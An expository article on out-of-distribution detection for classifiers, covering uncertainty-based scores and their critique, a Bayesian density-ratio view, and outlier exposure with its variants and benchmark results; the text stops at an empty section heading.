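# Alternatives to uncertainty-based out-of-distribution detection

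## What out-of-distribution means and where model uncertainty falls short

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different probability distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Engineers usually train and test a classifier as if every input will be ID, but deployed classifiers eventually receive OOD inputs. An ordinary classifier assigns one of its labels to any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that it often does so with high confidence, so the failure goes unnoticed. They proposed using the classifier's uncertainty about its label to detect OOD inputs, and this became a common method. It requires almost no extra computation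 and works to some extent, but uncertainty about a label is not the same as the probability that an input is OOD.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to label chest scans as clear, pneumonia or lung cancer. Let x be a scan and y its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which can change in several ways after deployment.

Covariate shift occurs when the input distribution P(x) differs from training but P(y | x), the rule that links an input to its label, stays the same. For example, the hospital may buy a new scanner that produces brighter images, which changes P(x) but not P(y | x).

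Label shift occurs when P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays fixed. In a bad winter, for example, pneumonia may rise from a tenth of the scans to a third, while each disease looks the same as before. Each scan could have appeared in the training data, so the shift can be detected only from the proportions in a batch. It still affects accuracy, because a faint shadow that probably meant nothing in July may well mean pneumonia in January.

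Semantic shift occurs when patients arrive with a disease that was not in the training data, so any label the classifier can give is wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the example of a diagnostic system that misjudges an unknown disease to explain why detection matters.

The line between semantic and covariate shift depends on what the labels mean. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with the labels "dog" and "vehicle". A cat belongs to a new class, but if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is only an unusual animal. Similarly, if the hospital had used the label "infection" instead of "pneumonia", a new virus would be a covariate shift, and "infection" would be the correct answer.

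Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, counts covariate-shifted images as ID because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. By that convention, a detector that flags every scan from the new scanner is making mistakes, even though the scans come from a different distribution. Detection research mostly targets semantic shift, and nearly all the OOD inputs in the experiments below belong to new classes.

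OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. A new lung infection with pneumonia-like shadows would be near OOD, and a holiday photograph uploaded by mistake would be far OOD. There is no agreed measure of this distance. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects as near OOD and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too diverse for them to divide its OOD datasets by meaning, so they divide them by how well existing detectors perform. In the benchmark's earlier version, *OpenOOD* (2022), far-OOD data also have an obvious covariate shift, so a good far-OOD result may depend heavily on image style.

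### From a score to a detector

A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and flags x if the score is at least a threshold λ. Here, a higher score means that the input looks more OOD. The operator picks λ, usually by deciding how many false alarms on ID inputs are tolerable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score over all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 describes one threshold: it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. (Some papers swap the roles of the two classes in this definition.)

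Suppose a detector scores 20 ordinary (ID) scans and 5 scans of the unknown disease (OOD), and the five OOD scans outscore 5, 12, 18, 20 and 20 of the ID scans. The OOD scan has the higher score in 5 + 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 75 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. To accept 95% of the ID scans, the threshold must lie between the two highest ID scores. The detector then flags the two OOD scans that outscore all 20 ID scans but misses the other three, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%, even though the AUROC looks respectable.

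Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far rarer than the other. If one scan in a thousand shows the unknown disease, then per thousand scans the detector above raises about 50 false alarms and catches 0.4 true cases on average.

### Scores from a trained classifier

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as their score and treat a low MSP as a sign that the input is OOD.

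Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that the probabilities are accurate. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean top probability was 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because detection depends on how the scores rank. It separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenery with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was lower for OOD inputs closer to the training data, at 75% for newsgroup topics left out of training and 61% for weblog text given to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire. They also used the same score to predict which ID inputs the classifier would get wrong, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10.

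Later scores use other functions of the logits, such as the largest logit, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, or the energy score, which is computed from the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Ensembles train several networks and average their predictions, so disagreement between the networks makes the averaged prediction more uncertain. Feature-distance scores use the layer before the logits and measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. One example is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which rescales each direction by how much ID features vary along it.

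### The case against uncertainty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no refinement of these scores will fix them. A softmax output expresses uncertainty about which ID label is right, assuming one of them is, not about whether the input comes from another distribution. In the paper's example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Training rewarded only features that distinguish cats from dogs, so if the airplane happens to have a few features typical of cats, the classifier confidently labels it a cat.

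If cats and dogs are equally common, an ideal classifier's probability for "cat" is the image's density among cats divided by the sum of its densities among cats and among dogs. Suppose a typical cat picture has density 1 among cats, while a picture of an airplane has density 10⁻⁹ among cats and 10⁻¹¹ among dogs. The airplane picture is extremely improbable as either, but its probability for "cat" is 99%. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so it doesn't reflect how small both are, which is the evidence that the picture is unlike anything in the training data.

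The mismatch produces errors in both directions, because a model can be confident on an OOD input and uncertain on an ID one. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show several objects, so more than one label is defensible and the model should be uncertain. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 images from 637 other classes that Yang and colleagues selected by hand to keep covariate shift small. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Yang and colleagues, using other networks, report about 80% for MSP when the ID side is all of ImageNet-1K, so ambiguity seems to account for much of the loss. A scan that shows both pneumonia and a tumour would cause the same problem in the hospital. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related overlap in classifiers trained on noisy labels,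 whose low-confidence mistakes on ID inputs score in the same range as OOD inputs.

Models also assign confident labels to OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks. They then tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the largest logit, the entropy and the energy score. On average, then, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts well over half of the OOD images. The rates ranged from 45% for a very large pretrained model on nature photographs to 83% for a small network on ImageNet-OOD, so better pretraining helps.

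The language experiment is weaker evidence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of about 95% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from image captions. SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and failing to flag a pair does harm only if the model also misclassifies it.

Feature distances have the same problem, since training does not push a network to learn features that its task does not need. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD class. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. On ImageNet models they also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given both ID and OOD features, to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do. Its error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5% even for the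 largest pretrained model. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a non-linear detector might find differences that a linear one misses. It is harder to dispute their finding that the feature directions that helped with one OOD dataset hurt performance on others. Using OOD data to keep only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

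A common defence of ensembles and Bayesian methods is that they capture epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model parameters given limited data, rather than ambiguity in the data themselves. Li and colleagues reply that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. Unlimited ID data would determine the parameters and eliminate this uncertainty, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment with three classes and a Bayesian last layer, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network. It is less clear how far this result carries over to full deep networks. Enough ID data determine a linear layer on fixed features, but a full deep network has many parameter settings that agree on all ID inputs and differ elsewhere, so the members of an ensemble might continue to disagree about OOD inputs however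 large the training set becomes.

### What the scores still achieve

None of this has displaced MSP. It uses only the output the classifier already computes, so it needs no retraining or extra data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best in every test. On ImageNet-1K, MSP had an AUROC of 76.0% for near OOD and 85.2% for far OOD. ASH, which prunes the network's activations before the logits are computed, reached 78.2% and 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, MSP did better on near OOD, with 88.0% to ASH's 75.3%.

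Some of the gains from newer scores come from reacting to how images were collected or framed rather than to what they show. ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a dataset gathered in a different way from ImageNet. But on ImageNet-OOD, where the image style matches, Yang and colleagues found no modern score more than about one point better than MSP. When they zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence stayed at 98%. On two newer scores, the original photograph ranked above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version ranked above only about 61%. Such scores would react to the hospital's new scanner more readily than MSP would.

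MSP does best when the aim is to catch wrong answers, whatever their cause. When Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison with misclassified ID images counted among the inputs to flag, MSP came first with an AUROC of 86.9%, about two points ahead of the next score. For a hospital that mainly wants to know which diagnoses to double-check, label uncertainty is close to the right quantity. Li and colleagues' objection is much weaker in that case, though it still holds if the hospital wants to discover the new disease.

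A competitive method can still have a high error rate. On ImageNet-OOD, no method clearly beats MSP, yet Li and colleagues measured FPR95 values of roughly 55% to 85% for it. The benchmarks may also overstate how well this whole family of methods works. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, reports that the standard scores degrade when all the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging, as they do for the chest-scan classifier.

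### The missing distribution

What a detector ought to report is the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of OOD inputs, and π the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

and the corresponding expression for P(ID | x) has (1 − π) p(x) on top and the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

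P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [q(x) / p(x)]

The factor with π is the same for every input, so the ranking of inputs depends only on the density ratio q(x)/p(x). No other score can accept fewer OOD inputs at a given rate of ID acceptance. The factor with π does affect the threshold. If 1% of inputs are OOD, q(x) must be more than 99 times p(x) for an input to be more likely OOD than not.

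The hospital has thousands of draws from p but can only guess at π. It has no draws from q, because a disease it had samples of would no longer be unknown. Li and colleagues use the same rule to show that a model of p alone would not be enough to detect OOD inputs, even without the misleading likelihoods that such models produce in practice. Ranking inputs by p(x) assumes that q is flat, meaning that OOD inputs are equally probable everywhere in the space of possible images. Some assumption about q is unavoidable, and it determines which inputs are caught, much as the best feature directions for one OOD dataset failed on the next. Even the exact ratio leaves errors where p and q overlap. For example, ImageNet includes violins but not violas, and the two are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph, which is why Yang and colleagues kept such classes out of their dataset.

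The main alternatives to uncertainty scores each add something that a trained classifier lacks. Outlier exposure adds auxiliary outliers that stand in for samples from q, and trains the network to respond to them differently. Generative modelling adds an estimate of p(x), and its corrected forms add a second density to compare it with. Selective classification adds penalties for errors and for abstaining, so that the system declines to predict when the expected penalty for a wrong answer is higher. Dataset-shift tests add a whole batch of inputs and compare its statistics with those of the training data. They need no model of q and can detect even a change in disease frequency. Methods for generalising across a shift add training data or assumptions about what stays constant, so that the classifier keeps working on the new scanner and nobody needs to flag its scans.

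## Training on auxiliary outliers

The hospital has no scans of an unknown disease, but it can easily get pictures that fit none of its three labels. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed also training the classifier on such pictures, called auxiliary outliers, so that it labels ID inputs confidently and spreads its probability evenly over the labels for everything else. This method, outlier exposure, helps only if what the classifier learns from the auxiliary outliers generalizes to OOD inputs it has never seen.

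### The training procedure

Outlier exposure usually fine-tunes a classifier already trained on the ID task, although training from scratch with the outliers can work better. Each training step draws a batch of labelled ID inputs and a batch of outliers, which need no labels. For each input x in both batches, the network produces K softmax probabilities f_1(x), …, f_K(x), one per ID label.

On the ID batch the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log f_y(x), which is small when the correct label y gets a high probability. On the outlier batch it is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U to the network's output:

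H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x′)

This is smallest when all K labels get the same probability. The full objective adds the two parts, with a weight λ on the outliers:

L = E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[H(U; f(x′))]

Suppose the chest-scan classifier receives a holiday photograph as an outlier and assigns 90% to "pneumonia" and 5% to each of the other two labels. The outlier loss is 2.03, and a uniform output would reduce it to log 3, or 1.10. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is that label's probability minus 1/K. A gradient step therefore lowers the pneumonia logit in proportion to 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.28.

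The ID batch limits how the network can do this. If real pneumonia scans share the features that pushed the photograph towards "pneumonia", weakening those features raises the loss on the scans. To lower both losses, the network has to learn features that the scans have and the photograph lacks. Ordinary training does not reward learning them, which was Li and colleagues' main objection to uncertainty scores.

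Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, using validation outliers separate from the test data, and kept them low enough that ID accuracy hardly changed. The deployed detector still uses MSP as the score, so it takes no more compute to run.

A generative model that assigns each image a density has no labels to flatten, so for this case Hendrycks and colleagues used a margin ranking loss. Let nll(x) be the negative log-likelihood of an image, which is high when its density is low, and let n be the number of pixels. For one ID image and one outlier, the loss is

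max{0, n + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

The loss is zero when the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the in-distribution image's by at least n, the number of pixels, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. They used it to fine-tune a PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image's pixels one at a time, which had already been trained on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, the model tended to give photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC on them was 15.8%, far below chance. Fine-tuning raised this to 75.8%, and raised the mean AUROC over eight OOD datasets from 65.8% to 83.7%. However, catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 images.

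### The original experiments

The 2018 experiments covered five image classifiers and three text classifiers. The image classifiers were trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of small photographs), Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution) and Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene). For the first three, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web scrape from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR images. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, the outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, minus the images in ImageNet-1K. For the text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia.

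Hendrycks and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which swaps the roles of ID and OOD inputs in the definition given earlier. The two definitions can give very different results. In the example with 20 ordinary scans and 5 scans of the unknown disease, catching 95% of the OOD scans means catching all five. The lowest-scoring one outscores only 5 ordinary scans, so the other 15 raise false alarms. FPR95 is then 75% by their definition and 60% by the earlier one.

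The results below are percentages, each averaged over ten runs and several OOD datasets, with FPR95 in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense.

| ID dataset | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with outlier exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
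| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The gains on text were as large. At 90% detection, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier of sentiment in film reviews.

These results were more convincing than earlier ones for two reasons. First, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same settings throughout and kept the outliers disjoint from the test data. Some previous methods had tuned their settings separately for each OOD test set, which amounts to knowing in advance what the unknown inputs will look like. Second, training on outliers also improved detection of inputs quite unlike them. The house-number classifier got better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs, although its training outliers were all natural photographs.

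But the house-number classifier was already close to perfect, and many of its test sets were noise patterns, textures and scenery, which are far OOD for a model of digits. On CIFAR-100, a harder case, catching 95% of the OOD inputs meant flagging more than a third of the ordinary ones, even after outlier exposure.

### What the trained network estimates

The loss determines what an ideal network would output, and this shows what outlier exposure measures. Let p(x) again be the density of ID inputs, and let r(x) be the density of the auxiliary outliers. At a given x, ID training examples turn up in proportion to p(x) and have label k with probability P(k | x). Outliers turn up in proportion to r(x), and their target is uniform. The expected loss at x is therefore

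−Σ_k w_k log f_k(x), where w_k = p(x) P(k | x) + λ r(x)/K

The best output minimises this sum subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero makes w_k / f_k(x) the same for every label, so each f_k(x) is w_k divided by the total of the weights. The total is p(x) + λ r(x), which gives

f_k(x) = [p(x) P(k | x) + λ r(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ r(x)]

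Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved this result and rewrote it in a more revealing form. Let

g(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + λ r(x)] = 1 / [1 + λ r(x)/p(x)]

This is the probability that x is an ID input if someone mixes ID inputs and auxiliary outliers in the ratio 1 to λ. The ideal output is then

f_k(x) = g(x) P(k | x) + [1 − g(x)]/K

The network's output is a mixture of the ordinary classifier's prediction and a uniform distribution, weighted by g(x). Everything the network has learned about OOD inputs is in g(x), which depends on x only through the density ratio r(x)/p(x). The best possible detector would use q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of the OOD inputs it actually receives, but outlier exposure substitutes r for q.

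In the example of the cat and dog classifier, the airplane picture had density 10⁻⁹ among cats and 10⁻¹¹ among dogs, so p(x) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an ordinary classifier is 99% confident that it shows a cat. With λ = 0.5, if the auxiliary outliers include many aircraft, r(x) might be 10⁻³. Then g(x) is practically zero and the MSP falls to 50%, the lowest possible value with two labels. If aircraft are rare among the outliers and r(x) is 10⁻⁹, g(x) is about one half and the MSP is 75%. If the outliers are all flowers and furniture and r(x) is only 10⁻¹¹, g(x) is 0.99 and the MSP is 98.5%. The detector then accepts the picture as a cat because, although it is very unlike the ID data, it is even less like the outliers.

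A real network only approximates this ideal. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that training may approach it extremely slowly, and that a network's architecture also shapes what it learns. Where neither dataset has examples, the loss barely constrains the output, which depends on how the network extrapolates. That is probably why a detector of house numbers could learn from photographs of nature to reject emojis. It also means that we can't predict from the loss whether the detector will handle another kind of OOD input equally well.

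There is a separate difficulty even when r and q are identical. The MSP of the ideal network is

1/K + g(x) [m(x) − 1/K]

where m(x) is the largest of the P(k | x). An ambiguous ID input has m(x) close to 1/K, which makes the bracket nearly zero whatever g(x) is. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins. Every coin has a national side and a side common to all countries. The right answer for a photograph of the common side is 1/K for each country, which is also the target for an outlier such as a poker chip. Outlier exposure therefore gives coins and chips the same score, although anyone could tell them apart. A chest scan with equally strong signs of all three labels would fare no better.

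### An outlier class or a separate discriminator

The coin problem goes away if the network has an output reserved for outliers. The simplest design adds a label to the K ID labels and assigns it to every auxiliary outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute a recent version of this design to Thulasidasan and colleagues, who treat the extra label as a way for the classifier to abstain. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy throughout. With outliers weighted by λ, the ideal probability of the extra label is 1 − g(x), and the ideal probability of ID label k is g(x) P(k | x). The detector can use either the extra label's probability or the largest probability among the ID labels, g(x) m(x), which is high only if the input looks ID and has a clear label.

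The other design trains a discriminator, a two-way classifier that separates ID inputs from outliers. Its ideal output is g(x). It can be a separate network or share all but its final layer with the ordinary classifier. The discriminator doesn't use the ID labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled ID data. When only a tenth of the ID training images had labels, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a discriminator and classifier with shared layers outperformed outlier exposure.

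All of these methods estimate the same two quantities, g(x) and m(x), but combine them differently. The energy score fits this pattern too, since fine-tuning that lowers the energy on ID inputs and raises it on outliers would ideally rank inputs by g(x) alone. A plain density model is also a special case in the ideal limit, because assuming a flat q amounts to using uniform noise as the outliers. A network that learns to tell photographs of cats from static learns little about other photographs, which helps explain why density alone is weak at detecting out-of-distribution natural images.

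Hendrycks and colleagues tried an extra class for outliers and found that it performed worse than flattening the ordinary outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues retested the designs with the same network, outliers and training schedule. They took their outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. The table gives each design's FPR95 in percent, now by the usual definition, which counts accepted OOD inputs. The last column averages five combinations of ID data and outliers.

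| Method and score | Ideal score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Five settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | m | 53.0 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 1/K + g(m − 1/K) | 15.2 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
| Outlier class, its own probability | g | 18.8 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Outlier class, largest ID label | g · m | 16.5 | 33.3 | 19.6 |
| Shared discriminator | g | 19.6 | 31.9 | 18.9 |
| Shared discriminator times classifier | g · m | 16.0 | 33.0 | 18.4 |

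Across the five settings, the methods that use outliers are within about 1.3 points of each other, and all are about 40 points better than the ordinary classifier. No design was best in all five. The earlier gap between outlier exposure and an extra class may therefore have come from details of training. Such details could also explain gains of a few points reported for new ways of using outliers.

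Sharing a network between the discriminator and the classifier mattered more than the choice of design. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator had an FPR95 of 23.5% when trained on its own and 19.6% when it shared features with the classifier. Sharing also lowered the FPR95 of the classifier's own MSP from 53.0% to 29.3%, even though no term in the loss pushed its label probabilities towards uniform on outliers. On CIFAR-100, however, the classifier's MSP barely improved (67.2% against 67.6%).

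Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend scoring by g(x) m(x) when nobody knows what inputs a deployed model will receive. This score can still separate euro coins from poker chips. Because m(x) doesn't depend on the outliers, it also provides some protection when they are badly chosen. The evidence for this protection comes from a test that deliberately used poor outliers, pictures of house numbers, for a classifier of ordinary objects.

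### Where the outliers do not help

Results differed sharply between far and near OOD data, which the averages in the table don't show. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 50% to zero on photographs of classrooms, from 76% to 0.5% on celebrity faces and from 48% to 10% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar-looking pictures, it cut FPR95 only from 60% to 54%. The discriminator alone did worse there than the ordinary classifier, with an FPR95 of 78%. When CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 was the OOD data, every method trained on outliers did worse than the ordinary classifier. FPR95 was 81% for plain MSP, 85% for outlier exposure and 95% for the discriminator.

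The density ratio accounts for this pattern. The CIFAR-10 discriminator accepted only 0.04% of OpenImages photographs held out from training, so it had separated ID inputs from its own outliers almost perfectly. Both CIFAR datasets came from the same scrape of tiny web images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues had to shrink the OpenImages photographs to that size. Their discriminator may have learned partly to recognise how a picture was collected and resized, which would work very well on OpenImages but would not help it detect a new class from the CIFAR source. A hospital that used holiday photographs as outliers would have the same problem detecting a new lung disease, because scans of it would resemble the ID scans far more than the photographs.

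Li and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and added an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes and used a language model's embeddings to estimate how similar in meaning each was to the training classes. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class. In terms of the ratio, a hamster is improbable among porcupines and keyboards but even less probable among cups and skyscrapers, so g(x) stays high.

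The experiment used only two outlier classes, far fewer than anyone would use in practice, so it doesn't measure how often a large and varied outlier set fails. It does show that the extra label can only mean "similar to these outliers" rather than "anything else". Li and colleagues conclude that an outlier class is suitable when the outliers represent the OOD inputs the model will encounter. They doubt that outliers can be representative in a setting such as autonomous driving, where each unexpected input is different.

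They also applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with outliers from 597 further classes of small ImageNet photographs (Tiny ImageNet-597). Detection improved on most of the OOD datasets but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They suggest that digits are too unlike the natural photographs in the outlier set. This is plausible but can't fully explain the result, because in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier exposed only to photographs learned to reject every sample of random noise, which is also unlike photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported a gain involving MNIST, but there the digits were the ID data and photographs were the outliers, so the two findings don't conflict. How well the training generalizes to inputs unlike either dataset seems to vary from case to case.

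Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell on ID images and fell by more than ten points under covariate shift, presumably because training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images also lowers its confidence on known classes when they look unfamiliar. Reported losses on ID data vary, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost none, with 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 95.2% for the ordinary classifier.

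### Softer targets for outliers

The uniform target treats every outlier as equally unlike every ID class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information, and they call the result over-softening. Their example is a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks that receives a school bus as an outlier. A school bus has much more in common with a truck than with a cat, but the uniform target penalises the network for any output that reflects this.

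Their replacement, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), builds each outlier's target from the network's own output. It divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying the softmax, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. If the logits for the school bus are 4 for truck and 1 each for cat and dog, the network outputs 91% truck and 4.5% for each of the others. With T = 2, the target is 69% truck and 15% for each of the others, whereas standard outlier exposure would set all three to 33%. This reduces the gradient on the truck logit from 0.58 under standard outlier exposure to 0.22.

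The temperature T is a learned parameter. One term of the loss pulls the softened target towards uniform, which raises T, and another pulls the network's output towards the softened target. The joint version updates T and the network together, while the alternating version updates T first, then holds it fixed and updates the network. In Wan and colleagues' runs, T settled between 1.5 and 2 and declined towards the end. The deployed detector doesn't use T, so it takes the same amount of computation to run as before.

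The theoretical argument for AOE is weaker than the idea behind it. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the mean MSP of ID inputs and that of OOD inputs, and they interpret it as showing that too much flattening narrows the gap. But a uniform output has the lowest possible MSP, 1/K, so for given ID scores, uniform outputs on the OOD inputs make the gap as wide as possible. AOE also has the same end point, because its target moves with the network's output and only a uniform output matches its own softened version. If gentler targets help, it must be because they interfere less with what the network learns about the ID classes or carry over better to new inputs, and only experiments can show whether they do either.

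The table shows their results as FPR95 in percent. The network is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. The outliers are Tiny ImageNet-597 for the two CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, they are images from the other 800. The column for random soft targets reports results when each outlier's target is unrelated to the image's content.

| ID data and OOD type | MSP | Outlier exposure | Random soft targets | AOE, joint version |
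|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8 | 52.6 | not tested | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4 | 35.2 | not tested | 33.1 |

AOE improves on outlier exposure in every row, usually by one to three points. The abstract reports slightly larger gains in two settings because it uses the better of the joint and alternating versions in each. The one large gain, on far OOD for CIFAR-100, should be interpreted cautiously. Random soft targets achieve about half of it, and they don't preserve relations between classes such as bus and truck, so that half must come from something other than those relations. Results in that row also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of two to four points for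 the three methods. On a WideResNet, the gain shrinks from 8.7 points to 1.3. Plain outlier exposure on that network had an FPR95 of 36.3%, much better than AOE on the smaller network.

Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that AOE behaves like ordinary outlier exposure when the outliers have little in common with any ID class, because the softened targets are already nearly uniform. For example, AOE would probably make little difference for a chest-scan classifier with holiday photographs as outliers.

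Their baseline results are at least as informative as those of the new method. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection by 24 points and far-OOD detection by only 4, the reverse of the pattern Bitterwolf and colleagues found. The near-OOD test data include Tiny ImageNet, which shares no classes with the outliers but comes from the same source, so the network had trained on very similar images. The two studies also used different networks and test sets, but in both, the largest gains may be due as much to the similarity between outliers and test data as to the training method.

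On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure helped little. It lowered FPR95 by about two points for near OOD and left it almost unchanged for far OOD, where AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%. AOE recovered only part of that loss, reaching 89.2%. T2FNorm, which changes how the classifier trains but uses no outliers, reached an AUROC of 93.4%, with an FPR95 of 25.3%.

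## Where the outliers come from

Outlier exposure uses the density r of its outliers in place of the density q of the OOD inputs met after deployment, so any choice of outliers is a guess about q. Collecting pictures assumes that OOD inputs will look like a broad sample of pictures, and generating outliers from the ID data assumes that OOD inputs will lie just outside that data. Unlabelled inputs from a deployed system are useful if future OOD inputs resemble present ones, and describing outliers in words works only if someone can name them.

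Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue from learning theory that the gap between r and q largely determines how well the detector works. One measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance W(q, r), the smallest average distance that samples of r would have to move to become samples of q. If the outlier loss ℓ(x) changes by at most L when x moves by one unit, then

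E_q[ℓ(x)] ≤ E_r[ℓ(x)] + L · W(q, r)

Ordinary outlier exposure lowers only the first term on the right. Wang, Fang and colleagues instead train on whichever distribution within a distance δ of the outliers has the highest loss. If q is within that distance, its loss can't exceed this maximum, so lowering the maximum protects against q too. But W(q, r) can't be computed without samples of q, so δ is also a guess. A δ large enough to include both holiday photographs and scans of a new lung disease would probably also include ordinary chest scans, which the network would then have to treat as outliers.

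Perturbing the outliers has brought modest gains. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested DivOE, a related method that perturbs outliers adversarially during training. DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet-1K.

### Collected images

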